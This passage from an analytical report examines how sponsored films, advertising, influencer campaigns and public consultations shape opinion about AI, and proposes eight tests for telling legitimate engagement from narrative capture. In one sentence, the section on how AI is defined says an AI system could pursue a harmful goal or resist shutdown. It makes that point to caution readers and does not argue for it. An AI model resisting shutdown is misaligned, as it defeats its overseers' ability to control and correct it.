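| First message | Straight after the first message | Two weeks later, after the industry's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | +0.11 | **+0.26** |
| Arguments and inoculation | +0.09 | **+0.31** |
| Arguments and the mother's story | **+0.19** | **+0.32** |
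| Arguments, inoculation and story | +0.10 | **+0.28** |

All four messages left people somewhat more supportive after they had heard the industry's side. But the inoculation and the story did not do detectably better than the plain arguments, so campaigners may get most of the benefit just by making their case first. The longest message, at about six minutes, made listeners argue back more than the plain arguments did. The story did not reduce arguing back, although narrative transportation is supposed to persuade people that way.

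These benefits were small compared with the overall fall in support. Among people who took part twice, support fell from 4.87 to 3.79, and every group lost about a point or more. Some of the fall could have come from the effect of the first broadcast wearing off. But the control group had heard no arguments for the proposal and still lost about as much as the others, so the industry's reply is the most likely cause of most of the fall. Confirming this would have required a group that never heard the reply.

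### Does it help to name the sponsor?

The Australian listeners knew that the second speaker represented the industry, and their support fell anyway. A message can therefore persuade people even when they know who sponsored it. To find out whether naming the sponsor weakens a message, researchers have to show people the same message with and without the sponsor's name.

Most experiments on sponsored content concern ordinary products. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans's 2016 study "Going Native" tested labels on advertisements written to look like news articles. Fewer than one participant in ten recognised them as advertising. Labels worked better in the middle or at the bottom of the page than at the top, and plain words such as "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones. People who recognised the advertising generally judged it more harshly. In 2020, Martin Eisend and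 colleagues combined the results of many such studies and found that disclosure lowered people's opinion of the brand and made them more resistant to the message.

A label can thus weaken a message if people notice the label. One that doesn't name the sponsor, like those on some posts for Build American AI, may only make viewers more cautious in general. The results for brands may also not apply to claims about public danger, which people have other reasons to believe or doubt.

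Voters predict that disclosure of AI industry funding would have a large effect on how they vote. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres.

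These figures probably overstate the effect on votes. Guardrails Action, which ran the poll, campaigns against the AI industry's political influence. The questions also drew attention to one fact about a candidate, which real voters may never learn and would consider alongside many others. Few people who prefer one party on taxes and abortion are likely to abandon it because of a candidate's donor.

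### Experiments on AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested short texts and pictures together on 1,936 Americans in March 2020. Participants saw a positive sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, a negative one saying that it could "spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. They also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly robots or film villains (including a Terminator), or no pictures.

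On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the positive sentence, 2.41 after the negative one and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the positive and negative sentences was statistically significant. The pictures, including one of a killer robot, had no clear effect by themselves.

Pictures did matter in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the positive sentence with voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the negative sentence with film villains. With only about 120 people in each of the 16 combinations, chance alone could separate the highest and lowest by roughly 0.3 points. But one would expect these two combinations to be the extremes, which makes the result more believable. It suggests that dystopian films may mainly strengthen warnings that people hear elsewhere. The Charles Koch Foundation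 paid for the study, though the researchers took responsibility for its design and conclusions.

Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave more than 3,000 Americans a definition of AI, then gave some of them a mock news article of about 400 words. Some read that AI would bring better health care, safer streets and personal teaching, while others read an article on the same subjects that stressed the risks. On a seven-point scale, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80.

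The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive article did not reduce it. If that result holds more widely, a company that wants lighter rules may gain little from positive stories about AI. The effect may depend on the subject, though, because positive messages did lower support for regulation in the experiment about AI's effect on the environment.

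Casual readers would probably react less strongly than these participants. The researchers removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article, so the people who remained in the two article groups may have been unusually attentive. The rule could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The articles also dealt mainly with everyday effects such as jobs, schooling and surveillance, so the study provides little evidence about beliefs in loss of control.

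Newer experiments suggest ways to influence opinion about AI without mentioning catastrophe. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about AI that stressed either progress or risk, and those who read about progress trusted AI more. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and the progress frame worked only indirectly, by reducing fear. The researchers call the effects modest. Still, unlike tobacco companies, AI companies have a product that can discuss its own dangers with customers.

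*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments based on the idea that people change their views when they learn that most scientists agree. Messages about scientific agreement raised support for socially beneficial uses of AI. A sponsor could use this method on advanced AI risk only by overstating how much experts agree.

Definitions can also act as frames. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of definitions of AI by the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. By their own account, roughly one in five participants came away with a different understanding of AI. The two most effective definitions made people think more about AI finding patterns in data and less about it being sentient or conscious.

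Saying that AI finds patterns is a reasonable way to explain current systems, but someone who learns that AI "only" finds patterns could wrongly conclude that it cannot get out of control. A system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a harmful goal or resist shutdown. FrameWorks Institute's published themes concern how people define AI, so they can't show whether people drew this conclusion.

### What films do to their viewers

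Experiments that use a sentence or an article are a poor guide to the effects of a feature film. Appel and colleagues showed full-length films to 56 students. One group watched *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends his robot helper. The other watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy of similar length and popularity about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Both groups answered questions about robots that care for elderly people after the film, and again online about two weeks later.

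Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots might do, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The estimated increase in willingness was 0.16 points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.65, so the experiment cannot rule out a fairly large one.

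Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt that robots fitted better into their own lives, and those students were more willing to use them. The study randomized only which film each student saw, so the later links between their answers are correlations. Students who already liked robots might have reported a better fit and greater willingness whichever film they watched.

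A sponsor might be satisfied with making a technology easier to imagine, but this can make people either more or less favorable to it. Someone who understands what a care robot does may decide they don't want one. The format may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Appel and colleagues describe, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than those who read an ordinary leaflet about it.

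Surveys can capture the effects of years of viewing, but they are weak evidence of cause because people choose what they watch. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of technology for uploading human minds to computers. This fits poorly with the idea that dystopias turn audiences against technology, since many stories about mind uploading are horrifying. But people who already like technology may watch more science fiction.

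Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same Americans in the spring and autumn of 2020. People who followed technology news became more favourable to AI over those months. Science fiction viewing predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following the news. At the time, 55% of coverage presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a potential disaster, and coverage may be less friendly now. Surveying the same people twice makes it easier to tell whether the news changed their minds, but it cannot prove it, since a growing interest in AI could lead someone both to read about it and to support it.

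Media habits may matter less for AI than for more partisan subjects. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that media habits predicted Americans' views of AI science much less well than their views of climate science. Views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. The researchers left open whether media exposure affects people's views.

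### How long do the effects last?

Most of the AI experiments measured opinion within minutes of the message. Scully used the longest delays of the controlled studies, which averaged about 16 days and never exceeded six weeks. These delays are too short to judge whether a film released in spring would affect opinion of a law debated in autumn.

Researchers have reasons to expect that a story's persuasive effect could either fade or grow over time. Scully and colleagues note that people tend to follow the most recent message they heard, and that earlier messages lose influence. Yet Appel and colleagues cite research in which the persuasive effect of fiction increased over time. One possible explanation is that people remember an idea but forget that it came from a story. If so, sponsored fiction could influence people for longer than an advertisement, even if its first effect were no larger.

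### The 2026 elections

In 2026 the AI industry's backers spent far more on persuasion than any experimenter could, and public opinion of AI stayed negative. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Shakeel Hashim concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes in the midterms, outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* disagrees somewhat, attributing the Democrats' victories partly to how they used voters' anxiety about AI.

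In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hashim. A lifelong Democrat could sincerely call AI a major factor and still vote as she always had. The question also combined AI with data centres, so a voter might have been thinking only about her electricity bill.

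The ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. Gage reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local measures on data centres across 10 states. Advertising about jobs and national competition failed to win over most voters in those places. It may still have narrowed the defeats, but establishing that would require a comparison with similar towns where no such advertisements ran.

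Flat national polls don't show that the messages had no effect, because the same comparison is missing. Without reassuring messages, concern might have risen as the models' failures became more alarming.

Opposing messages may also have cancelled each other out. Gage counts $27.9 million of super PAC spending on the side that favours lighter regulation and $44.4 million by groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry on populist grounds. Two equally persuasive campaigns could leave average opinion unchanged even if each changed many minds. Many of the networks' advertisements also never mentioned AI, so they did not test whether advertising changes opinions about it.

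Results for individual candidates are also hard to interpret, because the groups chose where to spend. Sledge found that the two largest networks put most of their primary money into races whose outcome was in doubt, but largely avoided contested seats in the general election. If a group supports candidates in safe seats, most of them will win even if its advertisements have no effect. Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two populist groups lost, but in an election this lopsided some of them would probably have lost anyway.

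### Why a real effect might not show up in a poll

A simple calculation shows how small a successful campaign's effect could look in national polls. It uses three numbers: the share of adults the campaign reaches, the change in opinion among them, and the half-life of that change, or the time it takes for half of it to disappear.

*national change = reach × effect × 0.5^(weeks since the message ÷ half-life)*

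If an advertisement reached 20% of American adults and made 7% of them stop worrying about AI, the share of adults who worry would fall by 1.4 percentage points (0.20 × 7). If half the effect disappeared each week, the fall would be 0.35 points after two weeks and less than 0.1 after four. The 7% matches the difference in the worked example from Maani's trials, and it is generous because those participants had to read the text.

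The table compares this with two other cases. All the inputs are assumptions, not estimates of any actual campaign.

| Campaign | Reach | Effect on those reached | Half-life | National change at its peak | Four weeks after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement seen once | 20% | 7 points | 1 week | 1.4 points | 0.09 points |
| The same advertisement seen every week | 20% | Builds up to 14 points | 1 week | 2.8 points | 0.18 points |
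| A popular film | 4% | 7 points | 8 weeks | 0.28 points | 0.20 points |

In the second case, each viewing adds 7 points to what remains from earlier weeks, so the total approaches 14 (7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on). Real campaigns would probably achieve less, because people tire of an advertisement and some come to resent it. The film reaches about the same share of the population as Futurama did. Its national effect starts much smaller than the single advertisement's but is larger after four weeks, because the calculation assumes that stories fade slowly. The assumed rate of fading is the least certain number in the table.

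An ordinary poll would miss all three. AP-NORC's September survey had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the difference between two such surveys would have a margin of about 4.1 points. If opinion were evenly divided, a pollster would need about 20,000 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point change.

A change of 1.4 points would still mean that more than three million American adults had changed their minds. It could also reverse the result of a ballot measure that would otherwise split 51% to 49%, if the advertisement ran in the last few days before the vote.

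## How can legitimate public engagement be told from narrative capture?

Even a small shift in opinion can decide a close vote, so it matters whether a sponsor won that shift fairly. Showing that a company paid for a film or study does not refute its claims, though critics often treat it as if it did. This mistake is called the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. For example, the recycling businesses that promoted the phrase "resource recovery and recycling" had a stake in it, but it was still more accurate than the phrase it replaced.

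Funding matters when people have to take a claim on trust. Suppose someone thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being safe. If an independent tester would call it safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it isn't, hearing the tester call it safe raises that chance to 82%. If the developer's spokesperson would call it safe 99% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, the same statement from the spokesperson raises the chance only to 52%.

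The spokesperson's reassurance is almost no evidence that the model is safe, but it isn't evidence of danger either. An unexpected admission that the model was dangerous would be much more informative, raising the chance that it was unsafe to 91%. That inference holds only if the company has nothing to gain from the admission, which critics of AI companies' warnings dispute.

Evidence that outsiders can check requires less trust in the sponsor, but the sponsor can still bias it by deciding what to study. In a 2017 Cochrane review of research on drugs and medical devices, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the difference. Some of it probably came from choices made before the studies began, such as which rival treatment to compare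 a drug with.

### Eight tests

Narrative capture means control over whether people produce contrary accounts, hear them and weigh them on their merits. An investigator can look for control at each stage by asking eight questions.

1. **Does the audience know who paid?** People need to know a speaker's interests to decide how much to take on trust. The name must also mean something to them. "American Mission" doesn't tell a viewer in Texas that a venture-capital firm supplied much of the money.
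2. **Did anyone other than the sponsor set the question?** A question can exclude an answer without anyone having to argue against it. People who are asked which companies will adopt AI first may never discuss whether anyone can control it.
3. **Could an unfavourable result appear?** If a process can end only one way, its result is no evidence that the sponsor is right. Contracts and scoring guides would show who could veto a script or withhold a finding.
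4. **Did somebody independent choose the voices?** Ten sincere people can give a false picture of public opinion if the sponsor picked them from a thousand because of their views.
5. **Does the message match what the sponsor says under a legal duty?** Companies take more care over statements that investors can sue over. If a company's advertising leaves out a danger that its prospectus describes, customers may be missing something important. Many non-profits and private investors publish nothing comparable.
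6. **Can people find rival accounts as easily?** Fair persuasion leaves opponents able to answer. This means equal access, not equal airtime. Tobacco companies benefited when journalists gave doubters as much space as the scientists who had shown that smoking causes cancer.
7. **Can the public change a decision?** This applies when a sponsor says it is consulting people. If no answer could alter what the company does, the exercise is publicity.
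8. **Would people accept the same conduct from the other side?** Most people examine a message more closely when they dislike it. Imagining the same budget, secrecy and selection in the service of the opposite message helps to correct for this.

The number of failed tests doesn't determine whether engagement is legitimate. An openly sponsored advertisement fails the second, third and fourth tests but is legitimate because nobody mistakes it for an inquiry. The same failures matter more when a sponsor presents the result as independent opinion or as what the public wants.

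### Six cases

The table applies the tests to Microsoft's anthology, the Future Vision XPRIZE, Build American AI's influencer campaign, the advertising that Public First Action funds through its super PACs, and Meta's 2025 forum on AI agents. The sixth case is "The Great Plan", a story by Karl von Wendt that won a prize in *Superintelligence Imagined*, the Future of Life Institute's contest for creative work about superintelligence and its risks. In the story, a president announces a grand plan to an ecstatic audience. Some of the people who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many new data centres and why nobody may ask questions.

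"Unknown" means that the public record does not settle the answer, and a dash means that the test does not apply.

| Test | Microsoft's anthology | Future Vision XPRIZE | Build American AI's influencers | Public First Action's advertising | Meta's forum | "The Great Plan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience knows who paid | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Yes | Yes, on the contest's page |
| Someone else set the question | No | No | No | No | No | No |
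| Unfavourable result possible | Partly; contracts unknown | No | No | No | Partly | Unlikely |
| Independent choice of voices | No | Partly; first cut unknown | No | No | Partly | Unknown |
| Matches statements under legal duty | – | – | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| Rival accounts as easy to find | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Public can change a decision | – | – | – | – | Unknown | – |
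| Acceptable from the other side | Yes | Yes, as promotion | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| **Verdict** | Open promotion | Open promotion with a narrow brief | Covert persuasion | Open aims, mostly hidden money | Real consultation with little power | Open advocacy |

All six sponsors set the question, so the second test alone cannot separate good conduct from bad. It is more useful to ask how narrow each question was. Microsoft's writers could depict a technology failing. Participants in Meta's forum could object to particular uses of AI agents, though the guiding question, which was where users saw the most value, presupposed that agents were valuable. Meta's critics would be right to complain if a campaign group asked only where users saw the most danger.

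None of these cases is narrative capture, because each sponsor's critics could still reach the public. To find capture, an investigator would have to apply the tests to most of the films, grants and consultations on a subject and see whether the same interests controlled them.

Build American AI is the easiest to judge, because some viewers saw posts that hid the sponsor. The group has also boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* reports that the group's recruitment advertisements had cost $500,000–600,000 by early March, or about a dollar per supporter. Campaigners of every kind pay to advertise petitions, and the people who signed up may well agree with the group. But a legislator who hears "grassroots" will probably imagine a movement that grew without an industry-funded recruitment drive.

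In June, OpenAI condemned attempts by authoritarian regimes to "covertly interfere in democratic societies". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the super PAC behind Build American AI. An important difference is that the Chinese operators OpenAI caught were using fake accounts, whereas Build American AI paid real Americans, some of whom may have believed what they posted. However, viewers in both cases didn't know who was behind the message.

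### The two hardest verdicts

The Future Vision XPRIZE is hard to judge because most of its parts are acceptable. It named its backers, let anyone enter and left the writing to the film-makers. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* also asked for hope. Entrants did not have to stick to the most probable futures, so their worlds could be "as hopeful as possible". Anyone who accepts that brief should accept a hopeful brief from Google, though Google also sells the technology.

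But the XPRIZE was narrow on the issue that matters most for advanced AI risk. Internshala paraphrased its core mission as portraying technologies such as AI "not as an existential threat" but as the main source of an abundant future. Sponsors were also close to the judging. An invitation from Moonshots listed Cathie Wood, whose firm ARK Invest sponsored the XPRIZE, among nine judges across the final event's two competitions.

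The public vote did little to widen the choice. Kelley (2026) explains in *Future Vision XPRIZE* that voters compared pairs of trailers from a top 50, after the organisers' reviewers had eliminated about 98% of the entries.

The contest is therefore legitimate promotion, but its films are not evidence of which future the public expects or wants. Publishing the reviewers' names and scoring guide would improve the contest, as would allowing films in which people flourish because they chose not to build something. The contest would be harder to defend if contests like it were the main way for new film-makers to get paid.

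Public First Action is hard to judge because its cause is popular. Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. The group also campaigns for rules that would bind one of its donors, Anthropic, which announced its gifts itself.

Viewers of the super PACs' advertisements still can't learn who supplied most of the money, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors. Many of the advertisements also didn't mention AI, so viewers might not have guessed what the donors wanted.

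The eighth test is useful for supporters of AI safety rules who may be tempted to excuse all this. They rightly object when Build American AI keeps its donors private under the same law. Public First Action could change the verdict by naming its large donors. Anthropic's gifts already deserve a better mark than the rest of the group's money because they were announced.

### Where the tests fail

The Australian radio experiment suggested that naming a sponsor may not undo the effect of its message. Disclosure may even make some speakers less careful. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not have to, and their listeners did not discount it enough.

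*Turning the tables on industry narratives* (Stuckler, Berteletti and McKee, 2026), a plan for answering industries that damage health, distinguishes transparency from accountability. A company can be completely open about harmful conduct and suffer no consequences.

The first test can also wrongly flag people who deserve protection. An engineer who anonymously reports a dangerous test result hides her name even though nobody is paying her to speak. Investigators should therefore ask about payment before they ask about identity.

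An open process can still produce a one-sided account, because people choose whether to take part. Film-makers who dread AI probably had little interest in a contest for hopeful films. Some teams that OpenAI funded to consult the public found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic. Investigators therefore need to compare the participants with the wider public, as well as check whether the organiser followed the rules.

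Capture may happen without anyone intending it. Da Costa, Mialon and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Co-Regulation, and "Soft Capture"*, examined 25 food companies and trade associations in Portugal. They collected public material from 2022 and 2023 and interviewed 18 people from government, industry, academia and other fields. Of the 534 examples of framing they found, 79% presented companies as good actors that cared about matters such as health and sustainability. Only three described compulsory health measures as unacceptable, and none attacked public-health officials or campaigners.

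The companies sponsored school programmes and nutrition events and worked closely with the authorities. In 2019 the government and industry associations agreed voluntarily to cut salt, sugar and trans fats. After negotiations, the agreement had weaker targets and longer deadlines than the World Health Organization's benchmarks. Interviewees also worried that a state with few resources had come to rely on companies' initiatives.

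Company websites, where self-praise is expected, were a main source for the study. da Costa and colleagues also did not test what anyone intended or how much the companies changed the law. Even so, an investigator who looked only for lies, lawsuits and secret payments would have found very little in Portugal. AI policy could develop in the same way if short-staffed ministries came to depend on companies for training, scenarios and technical advice. Officials might then rarely hear an account that the companies had not shaped, even if everyone involved sincerely wanted to help.

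### Labels on paid posts

Requiring paid influencers to name their sponsors seems the simplest remedy. American rules do so only in some cases. The Federal Trade Commission requires disclosure of paid commercial posts but not political ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). Four states require influencers to disclose payment for political messages, but only in state and local races.

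The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) explains a gap in federal election law. In January 2024 the Federal Election Commission extended its disclaimer rules to messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on other people's websites and platforms. But in explaining the rule, the commission excluded posts that a political group pays someone to create or share with followers.

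The commission's reasoning dates from 2006, when it decided not to require disclaimers from paid bloggers. It argued that campaigns already reported such payments, and that it would be unfair to ask more of bloggers than of others paid by campaigns. The Campaign Legal Center answers that campaigns now usually pay an agency, so the influencer's name doesn't appear in the report. For example, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one influencer-marketing agency in 2024, but that entry doesn't show which posts were paid for.

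A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June 2026 would require people to disclose clearly when a candidate or political committee has paid them. It would probably not have applied to Build American AI's posts, because the group is a non-profit that promotes policies. A rule for AI messaging would have to cover paid posts about legislation as well as elections. It would also have to require posts to name the original funder, because "Paid for by Build American AI" would mean little to most viewers. California already requires many political committees to list their three largest contributors in their advertisements.

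Disclosure rules are hard to enforce. California has one, but reporters found three TikTok posts in which paid influencers supported Katie Porter, a candidate for governor, without disclosing the payment. In seven other cases, the disclosure was in comments that TikTok had hidden as potentially offensive. One influencer said he had put it in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. TikTok's ban may therefore have encouraged people to hide the payments.

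The free-speech objection to labels is fairly weak when professionals are paid to influence an election. In *Citizens United* (2010), the US Supreme Court let corporations spend unlimited sums on independent election messages, but eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. The objection is stronger for small speakers. In 1995 the court protected a woman in Ohio who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A rule could respect both decisions by requiring labels only when speakers are paid more than a certain amount.

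### Naming donors and limiting money

Donor disclosure would reveal funding that labels miss. It would apply equally to Build American AI and Public First Action, and journalists could see whether apparently separate groups shared a funder. Stuckler and colleagues recommend disclosing research funding too, on the model of Open Payments, an American database of drug companies' payments to doctors. They report that such registers can change behaviour, although journalists use them far more than the public does. A register of AI companies' payments to researchers, think tanks and film-makers would probably also have its effect through a few reporters who know how to use it.

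Donors have a serious reason to object to disclosure, because publicity can expose them to threats. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep their names confidential. A narrower law could cover only large gifts for political or policy advertising and exempt donors who show that they face harassment. Few people who give a million dollars to an AI campaign face the dangers that NAACP members faced in 1950s Alabama, but the law must also protect donors to unpopular causes.

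The Campaign Legal Center wants to go further and overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. This would reduce the influence of Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic and wealthy donors on every side. But spending limits also restrict how many people a message can reach, and the officials who set them run for election themselves. Limits would also leave some speakers with a large advantage, because a famous chief executive can reach millions of people without buying an advertisement, while an unknown critic often cannot.

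### Independent funds and public records

In arm's-length funding, a company pays for research, films or public debate but gives up control of the results. The tobacco companies promised this in 1954 and then used their research committee to prolong a controversy, so the promise alone is little assurance of independence. Stuckler and colleagues cite the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World as a more recent channel for tobacco money.

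A better model is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied air pollution since 1980 with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Neither side can easily dismiss a result that it helped to pay for. AI companies on opposite sides of the argument over regulation could set up a similar fund. To pass the tests, it would need:

- several years of money paid in advance, so that no company could withdraw after an unwelcome film or finding
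- a panel, chosen by an outside body, that sets the questions as well as picking the winners
- a duty to publish every completed project, along with the reasons for the panel's choices.

Companies might not volunteer to fund independent films about AI. Legislators could impose a levy, but forcing companies to pay for speech raises a constitutional problem. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make mushroom growers pay for generic mushroom advertising. Four years later it allowed a similar levy on beef because the government controlled the message. A levy that paid for independent films might therefore be harder to defend than one that paid for the government's own messages. Ordinary taxes avoid this problem, but the funder would then be the government, which has its own stake in the message.

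Public archives help investigators check what sponsors have done. Koltai could compare political advertisements aimed at different voters partly because Google keeps a public archive of them, and Transformer used data from Google and Meta to estimate what Build American AI had spent. Payments to influencers usually leave no such record. For Model Republic, Philip Dowdell had to infer these payments from codes in thousands of links. Platforms could supply much of the missing record by adding paid posts to their existing archives.

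A deeper archive would hold contracts, creative briefs, scoring guides and requests for script changes, which would settle most of the unknowns in the table. Companies could deposit these documents with a university library for release after, say, five years, or a court could require the deposit as part of a settlement. Demanding every internal memo would intrude on private discussion and might persuade employees to stop writing things down. Contracts and payments are a better target because companies need accurate records of them for their own purposes.

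### The 2026 playbook

Stuckler and colleagues want public-health groups to prepare for industry messages instead of reacting to them. They propose six tactics, most of which would need adapting for AI.

| Tactic | How well it suits AI |
|---|---|
| Describe freedom as freedom from manipulation, in reply to talk of personal choice | Suits hidden sponsorship, but not loss of control, which no customer chooses |
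| Demand accountability when companies promise innovation | Suits AI well, because outsiders could check safety claims before a model's release |
| Warn people about misleading arguments before they hear them | Suits claims that are clearly false, but many disputed claims about AI are forecasts |
| Stress scientific agreement and explain uncertainty | Suits documented incidents, but experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe |
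| Answer quickly and with one voice | Speed would help, but unity would hide real disagreements among the industry's critics |
| Show the people who have been harmed | Suits present harms, but a story about a future catastrophe has to be fiction |

The three developed the playbook by discussing cases and published evidence, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Some parts have support. The three cite an analysis of 42 studies, with 42,530 participants, in which early warnings made people better at detecting misinformation. But much AI messaging is selective without being false, and someone trained to spot falsehoods may not notice what a hopeful film leaves out. The Australian radio experiment also found no detectable benefit from adding such a warning to a plain case.

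The playbook also calls for a shared messaging guide and a rapid-response centre, so that public health can "move from defence to offence". If AI companies spread a common script before their critics could speak, many people would call it propaganda. Public-health groups can answer that tobacco's harms are beyond serious dispute. The risk of an AI catastrophe is seriously disputed, so campaigners who used a shared script to warn of it would be open to the same complaint they make about the industry.

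Stuckler and colleagues also recommend keeping industry-funded science out of health policy, an approach that could do real damage in AI. It is reasonable when independent scientists can study the product, as they can with cigarettes or soft drinks, but AI developers may hold evidence of dangerous behaviour that outsiders could not have found. A government that ignored all company research would lose some of the best warnings it gets. It would do better to require developers to let independent teams repeat the most important tests.
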